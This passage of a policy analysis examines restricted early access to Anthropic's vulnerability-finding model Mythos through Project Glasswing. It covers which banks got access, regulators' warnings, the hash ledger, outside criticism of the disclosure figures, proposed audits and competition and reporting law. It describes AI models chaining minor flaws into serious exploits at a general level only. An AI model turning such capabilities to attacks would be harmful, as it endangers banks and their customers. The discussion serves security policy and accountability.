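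The age of bank software makes the problem worse. Many core systems are written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that few young programmers learn. Break-ins to these systems are rare, probably in part because few people understand them. Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the consultancy Celent, told American Banker that models like Mythos can read COBOL and quickly find ways to compromise it. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) cites a source who said that banks with access had found several hundred to thousands of flaws that the model ranked low to moderate. The model was good at combining such flaws into a serious one, so banks were fixing in days what they might once have left for weeks.

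Patching in a hurry is risky because a bad update can stop payments, just as an attack can. A spokesperson for the European Central Bank (ECB) told American Banker that banks must patch quickly but be careful not to bring systems down, and will have to rethink how much risk they accept.

### The regulators' warnings

Within days of the launch, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street banks to a meeting about Mythos and similar models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026). ProSight's *Mythos Is a Warning Shot for Bank Cybersecurity* cites a Bloomberg report that US officials urged major banks to use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems.

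Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, could only urge British banks to prepare for a model that most of them did not have access to. He said in April that regulators needed to assess the threat quickly. TechRadar's *Anthropic to present exposed Mythos flaws to global watchdog* reported in May that he had invited Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which he also chairs. The G20 countries created the board after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders.

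In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers on 28 August, Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for financial stability (Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He thought an incident could spread through common technology suppliers, shared infrastructure and cross-border business (InfoCom (2026), *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα*). He asked firms to prepare for several of them failing at once (Martin (2026), *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). That includes being able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

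The letter also concerns access. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that Bailey wanted safe and responsible release of models "on a global basis" to be a priority. What had happened to the banks he supervises gave him reason to ask for this.

### Which banks got in

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named in April. A source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been a member from the start (CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*). By mid-May, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley also had access.

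British banks expected to be admitted next. *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest among those asking for access. On 16 April, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said British institutions would get Mythos "in the next week" (*Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, Bloomberg, 2026). Five days later, sources told Reuters that banks in continental Europe might have it within days or weeks.

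Neither happened on time. On 13 May Frank Elderson, who helps run banking supervision at the ECB, said that euro area banks still had no access (ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026)). TechRadar reported that a request from the Trump administration had stopped Anthropic from distributing the model further. In July, three months after White's promise, the head of one of Britain's largest banks said the big lenders still had no date for access. By then only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the local operations of American lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Anthropic replied that it had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States and was working with the US government to add more partners.

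The banks left waiting had an alternative in GPT-5.5 Cyber, which OpenAI offered to nine leading UK banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, according to Retail Banker International. Anthropic maintained that Mythos was more capable and needed more caution. The newer Mythos Preview came out ahead in AISI's tests, which suggest that a British bank with OpenAI's model was somewhat behind JPMorganChase but far ahead of a bank with neither model.

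Banks with access to the model were still vulnerable. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research firm Evident, told American Banker that big banks expected to need a year to produce the necessary updates. A large bank admitted in April 2026 could still have been making repairs when comparable models became widely available.

### How protection reaches a bank outside

Reuters reported on 13 May that large American banks were helping to inform smaller banks without the model so they could prepare. One source said the large banks had been sharing data on their findings. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not give the number of banks warned. Glasswing's rules reportedly kept findings inside the programme until May, so the early warnings may have been fairly general.

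A general warning is still useful, because a small bank that learns that Mythos builds serious attacks out of minor flaws can fix such flaws sooner. Elderson gave euro area banks similar advice and suggested that they watch how banks with access change their priorities.

The main channel for such warnings is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit through which financial firms worldwide share information about attacks and weaknesses. Its members range from global banks to small local ones. FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) came out 12 days after the launch of Glasswing and was marked for unrestricted circulation, so non-member banks could read it too. It advises firms to patch internet-facing systems first, replace software that its makers no longer support, cut repair times from weeks to days,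 and use whatever AI models they can get.

This advice is sensible but doesn't describe any particular flaw, and a bank with a three-person IT department would take a long time to follow it. FS-ISAC also encourages members to work with one another and with suppliers to develop and test fixes before a flaw becomes public. If a member bank found a flaw in a product that hundreds of banks use, this cooperation could get the fix to those banks early, much as the Xen project's list does for cloud companies.

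The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC) is an American non-profit with a much narrower membership than FS-ISAC. Eight of the largest US banks set up its forerunner in 2016, and it took in energy companies in 2020. It studies how the failure of one critical operator or shared system could bring down others, and works with the US government to reduce that risk. Its founders included all five of the big banks that had Mythos by mid-May, so those banks already had a forum to compare what they found with the model in systems they share. A small bank would not belong to ARC and would benefit only when members fix something it also depends on. FS-ISAC is more useful to a bank that needs immediate, practical guidance.

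Some community bankers told ProSight, a financial industry association, that they would rely on industry groups and big banks. A senior credit official at one bank said smaller institutions also depend more on their vendors.

How well that works depends on who owns the flawed code. One patch to shared software such as Linux can repair it for everyone, while a program that only one bank uses has to be searched separately. A core processor's ledger falls between the two, because its code is private but many banks depend on it. Suppose a core processor serves 800 banks with 20,000 customers each. Admitting the processor gets the ledger searched once, on behalf of 16 million people. Admitting the banks instead would take 800 decisions and would probably not give any of them the processor's source code. If the processor runs the ledger on its own machines, it can also install the patch for all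 800 banks at once.

A convenor that treated Anthropic's figure of 100 million as a minimum would turn away the processor, whose figure is 16 million, even though it could do more for small banks than any other applicant. Admitting the processor would still leave some work undone. SouthState Correspondent says many of the flaws lie in the connections between systems, and each bank has its own connections.

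### Country, ownership and size

In July, two banks in London could have had different access because one had an American parent. Anthropic is stricter about Chinese ownership. It bans any company more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries Anthropic does not serve, wherever the company operates.

The security argument for the Chinese rule resembles Microsoft's reason for limiting its early warnings. It is a much weaker reason to exclude Barclays or a German savings bank, and European officials objected to being left out. Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. His colleague Michael Theurer urged the European Commission and European governments to press Anthropic or Washington for access, according to it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos*. They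 had to ask because European law gave them no power to require it. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that the EU's rules on banks' digital resilience oblige a bank to manage its technology risks but give it no right to anyone's model.

Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* says Japan gained access while Europe was still waiting. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries.

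Anthropic narrowed access again in September with Mythos 5.1. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that Anthropic limited the new model to a small number of vetted organisations, all in the United States for now, with no timetable for adding others. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that AISI did not get the model for testing before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. In June Anthropic had named safety testers among the groups it would prioritise in later expansions.

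Bailey objects to dividing access by country on practical grounds. In a July speech he said that "no country can seal itself off" from systems that cross borders. If an attack stops a large London bank from making payments, American banks expecting that money go short. The American government therefore has some reason to protect foreign banks if it wants to protect its own. Excluding allies may also push them towards other suppliers. Harriet Rees, a bank executive whom the British finance ministry appointed to advise on AI, told Reuters that Britain should build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China.

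Small banks can be left out even when their nationality does not exclude them. Reuters' sources said that the cost of Mythos put off smaller American banks, which also lacked the computing power to use it. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. Mike Krieger of Anthropic said the price should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to fund the business. The $100 million in credits helped organizations that had already been admitted, many of which could have paid for access themselves.

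Lack of skill is a further barrier. Adam Meyers, a senior manager at the security company CrowdStrike, told Reuters that he and his team spent an entire weekend working out how to use Mythos before they began looking for bugs, and had to build "a whole methodology" around it. If specialists needed that much preparation, a bank with one security officer could have access for months and get very little out of it.

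### The advantage to companies that sell security

Early access also gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over most of their rivals, which had to wait. The two companies could learn to use the model in April, repair their own products sooner, and tell customers that they had worked with a tool nobody else could buy.

Customers may come to demand that suppliers check their code with frontier AI. Sumeet Chabria, a banking consultant quoted by American Banker, advises banks to treat a supplier as a liability if it cannot show that it does so. This is prudent for a bank, but it means that a small security company outside the coalition could lose sales because of Anthropic's choice of members, even if its product is sound. The company could try to satisfy Chabria's test with a public model, but a nervous buyer will probably prefer a supplier with access to Mythos.

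There is still a good defensive reason to admit these firms. A security company monitors thousands of customers' networks, so what it learns can protect a hospital that would never qualify for access itself, and a flaw in its product endangers all of those customers. A convenor could keep that benefit and reduce the unfairness by admitting competing security companies at the same time. Anthropic moved some way towards this when Netskope and Rubrik reportedly joined in June. Nobody has published figures on how much business early members gained, and the advantage may prove small, but it was largest in the first two months, when organisations were lobbying Anthropic for access.

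### Anthropic's reasons for starting small

Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* quotes White as saying that the company wanted to learn from what a small group found "in a very contained and controlled manner" before adding more. One of Reuters' sources said expanding access to European banks involved checking that they could receive the model securely. These are fair reasons for caution. Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that organisations with access become high-value targets, and he wanted continuous checks that they were meeting the conditions.

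Security conditions can justify leaving out a hospital whose staff share passwords, but they do much less to explain why big British banks waited longer than American ones. The British banks answer to demanding regulators and face the same attackers, and OpenAI was willing to give nine of them access to its own restricted model. The American government's request is a more likely reason for their long wait than any weakness in their security.

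Anthropic had to vet each organisation and could not have vetted hundreds of thousands in a month. That limit justifies making some organisations wait, but it does less to justify the order in which they were admitted. Anthropic chose to begin mostly with large American technology companies. Admitting Microsoft and the Linux Foundation early was defensible because their repairs reach nearly everyone. Admitting a fifth Wall Street bank while no core processor was publicly known to be a member was less defensible, because a core processor would probably have protected more people per hour of Anthropic's time.

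Anthropic also answered that the organisations left out would get access later. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which Koopman (2026), in *'Safe' version of Anthropic's Mythos model hits market*, describes as having the core architecture of Mythos, but it suspended the model within days. British banks were told in April that they would get access "next week" and still had no date in July. An excluded organisation would therefore have been unwise to plan around such promises.

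The October tiers did more for small organisations. A small bank can apply for Defense Access without claiming that 100 million people depend on it. If Anthropic approves the application, the bank still needs someone who can spend a week learning the model, and then time to make the repairs.

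## What a coalition must tell people outside it

A small bank that Anthropic turns down, or that has nobody to run the model, depends on what Anthropic and the coalition's members tell others. Whether they must tell anyone is a question of accountability. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability narrowly. Under his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and justify its conduct there, and if the forum can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or a professional body, and the consequences can be as informal as a damaged reputation.

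Transparency is weaker than accountability because a company can publish figures without having to answer questions about them. Answering questions voluntarily is also weaker, because the company can stop when the questions become awkward.

By Bovens's definition, the clearest accountability in Glasswing is that of the members to Anthropic, which monitors their use of the model, judges whether they have broken its policies and can remove them. Only governments have had comparable power over Anthropic. After the White House directive in June, the company had to satisfy the Commerce Department before it could offer Mythos 5 again, at first only to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026).

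Individual members of Congress can ask questions, but their letters do not compel an answer. Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about incidents in the company's test environments, a separate matter from Glasswing, and repeated a question from 10 August that the company's first reply had not addressed.

The table shows what each party has committed to do, excluding any legal duties. Anthropic appears twice because another organisation could one day run a coalition using Anthropic's model.

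| Owed to | Anthropic as convenor | A member | Anthropic as AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whatever its unpublished agreements with members say | Repairs to its own products, on a timetable it sets | The service they pay for, which Anthropic can end for a breach of policy |
| Maintainers | No published promise to make members report flaws to them | No fixed duty; if it shares a flaw, it must follow disclosure norms | For flaws Anthropic finds itself, a private report, usually reviewed by a person |
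| Non-members | Lessons and recommendations, as far as Anthropic can share them | Nothing, though it may share findings | Published conditions for access, with no outside appeal |
| The public | A report within 90 days of the launch | Nothing about how it used the model | A dashboard and ledger of Anthropic's own open-source findings |
| If it fails | Bad publicity and questions from Congress | Removal by Anthropic for a breach of policy; lost customers | Lost customers; government restrictions |

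### The confidentiality rule

Anthropic said that the rule keeping findings inside the programme in April came from the partners. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported for Reuters that the partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, only confidentiality protections in the agreements partners signed. That distinction would have made little difference to a partner that wanted to warn someone outside the programme.

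Both of the partners' worries are reasonable. A list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's payment system would show an attacker where to start, and a company known to keep such lists is a more attractive target. These are reasons to keep quiet about a member's own code, but they are poor reasons for not telling a supplier about a flaw in its product, because usually only the supplier can repair it.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reprinted in his office's *RELEASE* (2026). He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software. He accepted some vetting of who receives the information, and he asked OpenAI to adopt the same approach in its own scheme. His office announced on 18 May that Anthropic had changed the rule "following"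 his letter.

The dates make that doubtful. Quartz reported that Gottheimer sent the letter on a Monday, apparently 18 May, but Babu reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Gottheimer may have raised the matter privately earlier, and he was not the only lawmaker applying pressure. On 13 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a letter in which other lawmakers asked the White House for clearer and more consistent standards on how companies share and restrict such models.

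Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security, a security company, told Security Boulevard that Anthropic was more likely reacting to Daybreak, OpenAI's rival programme (*Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings*, 2026). Anthropic said that it had adapted the protections as the programme matured. All of these pressures favoured letting partners share their findings, and nothing public shows which mattered most.

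The new terms generally let partners disclose their membership of Glasswing and share findings, methods, tools and code "at their own discretion". The published terms do not require them to share. Zhang called this discretion "a major gray area", since no law or industry convention governs how a member should use it. She also asked how a member could know which other organisations have the same flaw.

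Suppose a water company in the coalition finds a flaw in a pump controller that 60 other water companies also use. In April it could not warn them. Since May it has been allowed, but not required, to warn them, but it probably doesn't know who they are. The controller's maker knows, because it sold them the controllers. A rule that members must report a confirmed flaw to the maker within, say, seven days would therefore answer most of Zhang's second objection without spreading the details widely.

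Such a duty would have drawbacks. Jacob Warner of the IT company Xcape told Security Boulevard that he welcomed the new terms, but warned that they could bring too many complex AI-generated reports for people to sort by hand. Limiting the duty to flaws a member has confirmed would help. Some members might also search less of other people's code if every discovery created work for them, although most would still want the products they rely on to be fixed.

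### The report promised within 90 days

At the launch, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the fixed vulnerabilities and improvements it could disclose. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by a critic of the project, advised organisations to wait until that date before making any decision that rested on Anthropic's claims about the model.

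Anthropic published its initial update on 22 May, halfway through the period. The update gives totals of flaws found and examples from a few partners. Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with over five times its usual number of patches, and a partner bank had used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The update describes one open-source flaw more fully. The flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

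This update partly fulfils the promise by reporting what Anthropic had learned, above all that fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. But it doesn't say how many flaws the partners had fixed, so readers can't tell whether it was 500 or 9,000 of the 10,000 serious ones they claimed to have found. Anthropic said it would provide much more detail once users had widely installed the patches, but set no date.

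No separate, fuller report seems to have appeared by 6 July. The Glasswing page, which Anthropic updated in October, still contains the April promise and mentions no such report. Anthropic could fairly argue that the May update was the report, since it came early and covered each subject to some extent. But its title, *An initial update*, led readers to expect another.

Anthropic had also promised to work with leading security organisations on practical recommendations, which might cover seven subjects, from disclosure to standards for regulated industries. In May it advised developers to patch faster, and network defenders to keep thorough logs and require more than a password at login. It acknowledged that this advice "is not new".

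Publishing details of unrepaired flaws just to meet a deadline would have been irresponsible. But attackers would have learned almost nothing from the number of flaws people had confirmed in partners' software and the number repaired.

### How the hash ledger works

Anthropic's dashboard has a ledger that gives outsiders one way to check the company's claims about flaws that are still secret. The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software, not those that Microsoft or a bank finds in its own code.

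The ledger relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512, whose fingerprints are 128 characters long. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a document from its fingerprint or to write a second document with the same fingerprint.

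Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw on 1 October and reports it to the maintainer that day. It writes a record *m* that includes the project, the flaw's location in the code, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. It then computes the fingerprint *h* = H(*m*), where H is the hash function, and publishes only *h*. If the deadline passes on 30 December, Anthropic publishes *m*. Anyone can then compute H(*m*) and compare it with the *h* published earlier. If Anthropic had raised the severity from medium to critical in the meantime, the fingerprints would not match.

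Anthropic says that a ledger entry has only the fingerprint and a date until it reports the finding to the maintainer. It then adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw. It never deletes a fingerprint, even if it withdraws the finding, so it cannot hide how many findings it has withdrawn. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, including some for findings that Anthropic had not yet reported.

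A matching fingerprint proves that the record existed when the fingerprint was published and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the date printed beside it is correct. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November, it had replaced that claim with a warning that the date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the fingerprint.

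This matters when two people find the same flaw. Suppose an independent researcher reports a flaw in July, and an entry dated June for the same flaw first appears in the ledger on 26 August. The fingerprint shows that Anthropic had the record by 26 August, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the June date. An outsider who wants firmer dates has to regularly save copies of the ledger.

A fingerprint also cannot show that a flaw is real or important, since a false record can have a valid fingerprint. Severity ratings, for example, can vary depending on who assigns them. By November, security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 1,430 ledger findings that Claude rated high or critical, and had given 96% of them one of those two ratings. But in a smaller set of findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting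 to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

The two sets of findings differ, and Anthropic notes that maintainers often apply project-specific rules. But maintainers usually know best how people use their software, and Anthropic hires the security firms. The ledger can prove what rating Claude gave, but not whose rating was right.

### What outsiders found when they checked

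Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Anthropic's public record since April. The ledger did not exist then, so he searched CVE records. VulnCheck reported that 40 of them credited Anthropic's researchers and only one named Glasswing. This was weak evidence against the project, because most of its findings were still secret.

In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger in the nearly three weeks since launching it. The ledger listed 27 repaired flaws, whereas the announcement mentioned 88 published advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, though extensions might explain some of those. The one CVE record that Anthropic had publicised in April, for a flaw in FreeBSD, was missing from the ledger.

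Garrity looked again after the August update and found that the figures still did not agree. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while the ledger listed 202. A separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, and the main ledger had 82. Eighteen of the flaws Anthropic disclosed had been patched before it reported them, probably because someone else had found them first. He suspected that the ledger was partly AI-generated and that people had not checked it enough.

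He doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its reviewed findings were real, partly because the ledger had more withdrawn entries (245) than repaired ones. But withdrawals are a poor count of false alarms, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the record, which creates a new fingerprint, or when the flaw turns out to be already known. His criticism of the mismatched totals is stronger, because a public ledger is meant to let outsiders add it up.

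The record has improved since then. By November Anthropic had listed the FreeBSD flaw, added updates in October and November, and explained why three totals had fallen. It now keeps a mistaken advisory number visible with a line through it. Garrity's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic did not have to answer him, and he could impose no consequences beyond bad publicity.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected more broadly in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He thought there was "something fishy" about a project that found so many flaws when maintainers had patched so few, and called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also stated flatly that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers replied that Schneier could not know that either without the missing data.

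Anthropic had argued in the May update, two weeks earlier, that full details would have put users at risk and that maintainers were overloaded. These arguments account well for the lack of detail on individual flaws and for the slow repairs, but they do not explain why the partners' results were mostly reported as a combined total of discoveries.

Members of Congress wrote, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, that Anthropic had withheld several details of its disclosure process because nearly all the flaws were unpatched. But Anthropic could describe who tells whom about a flaw, and when, without revealing where any flaw is. It has since published much more about its own process, though little about coalition members' processes.

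Some outside evidence suggests that attackers exploit flaws found with AI about as often as flaws in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery by all kinds of finders and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%). AI tools therefore don't seem to be finding mainly trivial flaws, at least among those that receive a public record.

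### Published criteria, appeals and audits

Since October, Anthropic has published criteria for its three tiers, which help applicants it has refused. A rejected bank can now see which document it failed to supply, but it can still take its case only to Anthropic. The Xen project lets rejected applicants appeal through its ordinary governance process. A convenor could do something similar by having two or three outsiders review refusals, and they would need to see only the application. Even with criteria and appeals, a member could leave the pump controller's flaw unreported, and the public would not know how many repairs the partners had made.

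An outside audit would do more to address claims that nobody can check. An auditor could pick 300 of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws at random and test whether each was real, as serious as claimed, and repaired. If 90% of the sample were real, the true share would probably be within about 3.4 percentage points of that. OpenSSF's Robinson estimated two to eight hours per report, so the work would take 600 to 2,400 hours, or up to six weeks for ten people. The auditor could publish the percentages without naming any product.

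Anthropic has already accepted this kind of scrutiny elsewhere. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR was still able to disagree in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

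An audit of Glasswing would be harder to arrange because the members own most of the evidence. Apple or a bank might refuse to show an outsider its unrepaired flaws, for the same reasons that partners wanted confidentiality. The auditor could begin with repaired flaws, which are less dangerous to reveal, and a convenor could make cooperation a condition of access. It would also matter who chose the auditor, because Anthropic pays for much of the checking today and a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient.

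### End dates and an independent body

Setting a date for explaining the restriction is safer than setting a date for ending it. The convenor would have to publish, every six months for example, why it was still restricting the model, how close the best freely available models had come to matching it, and how many applicants it had refused. Missing a deadline would embarrass the convenor but wouldn't release anything dangerous. If Anthropic had instead promised in April to release Mythos Preview after six months, it might have had to do so in October whether or not its safeguards worked.

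Confidentiality between members and the convenor can have a firmer limit. A member's duty to keep a flaw secret could end 30 days after the patch, which is how long Anthropic will generally wait before publishing technical details of its own findings. Under that rule, the promised report could have covered every flaw that partners had patched by early June.

All these arrangements would be more credible if someone other than Anthropic enforced them. The independent body that Anthropic suggested at the launch does not seem to have been founded. The closest thing to it is Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared response team, which *Policy Pulse* dates to 25 June. But its announced job does not include deciding who may use a restricted model or hearing complaints about a convenor, and if it did, founders such as Anthropic and OpenAI would be judging themselves.

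To hold a convenor to account, a body would need the power to see unpublished records, demand answers, publish its conclusions and impose some penalty. Anthropic could grant these powers by contract, without a new law. For example, it could let the body overturn a refusal of access, or agree to admit no new members while a promised report is overdue. Halting admissions would hurt the organisations waiting to join, so a payment to open-source maintainers might be a better penalty.

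The body could inspect a sample of flaws on the members' own machines and keep only the results, instead of holding a copy of every flaw, which would make it an obvious target for attackers. Staffing it would probably be harder, because many of the people who can judge whether a flaw is serious work for the developers, the members or the security firms that depend on them. Maintainers and non-members have the most reason to ask awkward questions, but somebody would have to pay them for their time.

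## Competition law, reporting duties and government control of access

General law applies to a coalition whether or not its convenor consents, whereas an independent body could police the coalition only with powers the convenor gave it. Legislators wrote nearly all of this law before early-access coalitions existed. Competition law limits what members may agree among themselves, and a new European law requires manufacturers to report some flaws. The most drastic intervention so far came under US export law, which overrode Anthropic's choice of customers for 18 days in June 2026.

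### Choosing customers and excluding rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. A company acting alone is therefore largely free to choose its customers, as the Supreme Court recognised in Colgate (1919). A security company that Anthropic turns down has no claim under Section 1 unless Anthropic agreed with another party to refuse it. Under Section 2, the security company would have to show that Anthropic has monopoly power, which is difficult now that OpenAI and Google also offer restricted security models.

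US antitrust law rarely requires even a monopolist to supply a rival. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company that had no good business reason to stop selling a joint ticket with its smaller neighbour after years of profiting from it. The Court has since described that case as close to the limit of antitrust liability. A company that Anthropic never supplied would struggle to rely on it. A security company that lost access while Anthropic promoted its own scanning tool, Claude Security, would have a better argument.

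The law is much stricter if members agree to keep a rival out. If two security companies in the coalition threaten to leave unless Anthropic refuses a third, and Anthropic gives in, lawyers would call this a group boycott. In Klor's (1959), the Supreme Court condemned a similar arrangement, in which a department store was accused of getting appliance makers to stop supplying the shop next door. The excluded company would need good evidence of an agreement, because a refusal that follows an existing customer's complaint does not prove one. Courts also usually ask whether the group controls something that rivals need to compete. In April 2026 a security company could plausibly have argued that it needed Mythos to compete.

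The closest precedent may be Associated Press v. United States (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of newspapers whose by-laws made it hard for a member's competitor to join. The Supreme Court held the by-laws unlawful, even though newspapers could also get news elsewhere. A coalition whose members voted on their rivals' applications would be open to the same legal challenge. Glasswing's members have no vote, so they are less able to hold Anthropic to account, but a boycott is also harder to allege. An independent body run by its members would face more legal risk than Anthropic does, and would be wise to judge applicants only by published security criteria.

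EU law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that consumers share and meet other conditions. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Under the Bronner judgment (1998), a dominant company that refuses to supply a rival breaks the law only if the rival cannot do without the product, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition from that rival, and the refusal has no objective justification.

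The Court of Justice relaxed this test in 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto. If a dominant company developed a platform for others to use, refusing a rival access can be an abuse even if the rival could survive without that access. A European security company might argue that Mythos is such a platform, since Anthropic lets selected companies build products on it. The security company would first have to prove that Anthropic is dominant. The Court also accepted that a threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal. Anthropic would presumably make a similar argument about misuse, but that argument would become less convincing as comparable models became public.

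The developers are also rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI may each restrict access to a model, and their similar prices for restricted models are lawful if each company set its own. If they agreed on those prices, no security benefit would excuse the agreement. Agreeing on which banks to refuse would also be legally risky, even if each company could lawfully have refused the same banks alone.

### What rivals may tell one another

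In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal competition law, issued a joint policy statement on sharing cyber threat information. They said they did not believe that competition law was, or should be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Companies usually share technical facts, such as the signature of a malicious file, which are of little use for fixing prices. The agencies worry far more about rivals exchanging future prices, output or business plans. They would still examine what each group shared and how the sharing affected competition, and their statement does not bind courts.

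By that reasoning, Google and Microsoft can safely tell each other about a flaw in Linux. An agreement to release patches on the same day, like the one vendors made for the DNS flaw in 2008, limits each company's freedom but has an obvious protective purpose. An agreement not to advertise faster patching than the other members would have no such purpose.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets companies share threat information with the government and each other. Companies that do so are protected from competition law and some lawsuits. The Act's definition of a threat indicator includes the information needed to describe a vulnerability, so it can cover a coalition member that warns another about a flaw. But the Act states that it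 does not permit boycotts or price-fixing, so it would not protect an agreement to keep such a warning from a rival.

Congress has repeatedly let this protection expire or nearly expire. The Act's original ten years ended on 30 September 2025. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes an extension to 30 January 2026, after which the Act expired again. President Trump revived it four days later, until 30 September 2026, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026.

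MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would keep the Act in force through 2035. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the extension in the bill. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill, because a July vote to do so failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), is that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

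If the Act lapsed, sharing would not become illegal. The 2014 statement would still offer guidance, and the Act would still protect information that companies had shared before it expired. But companies' lawyers would probably take longer to review new exchanges, which would use up part of members' head start.

### When the law requires a report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to report it simultaneously to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. It must also inform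 affected users.

For this reporting duty, a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The duty therefore does not arise when a coalition member's model finds a flaw and builds a working exploit in a test. It probably would not cover most of the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners claimed to have found, though manufacturers can report such flaws voluntarily.

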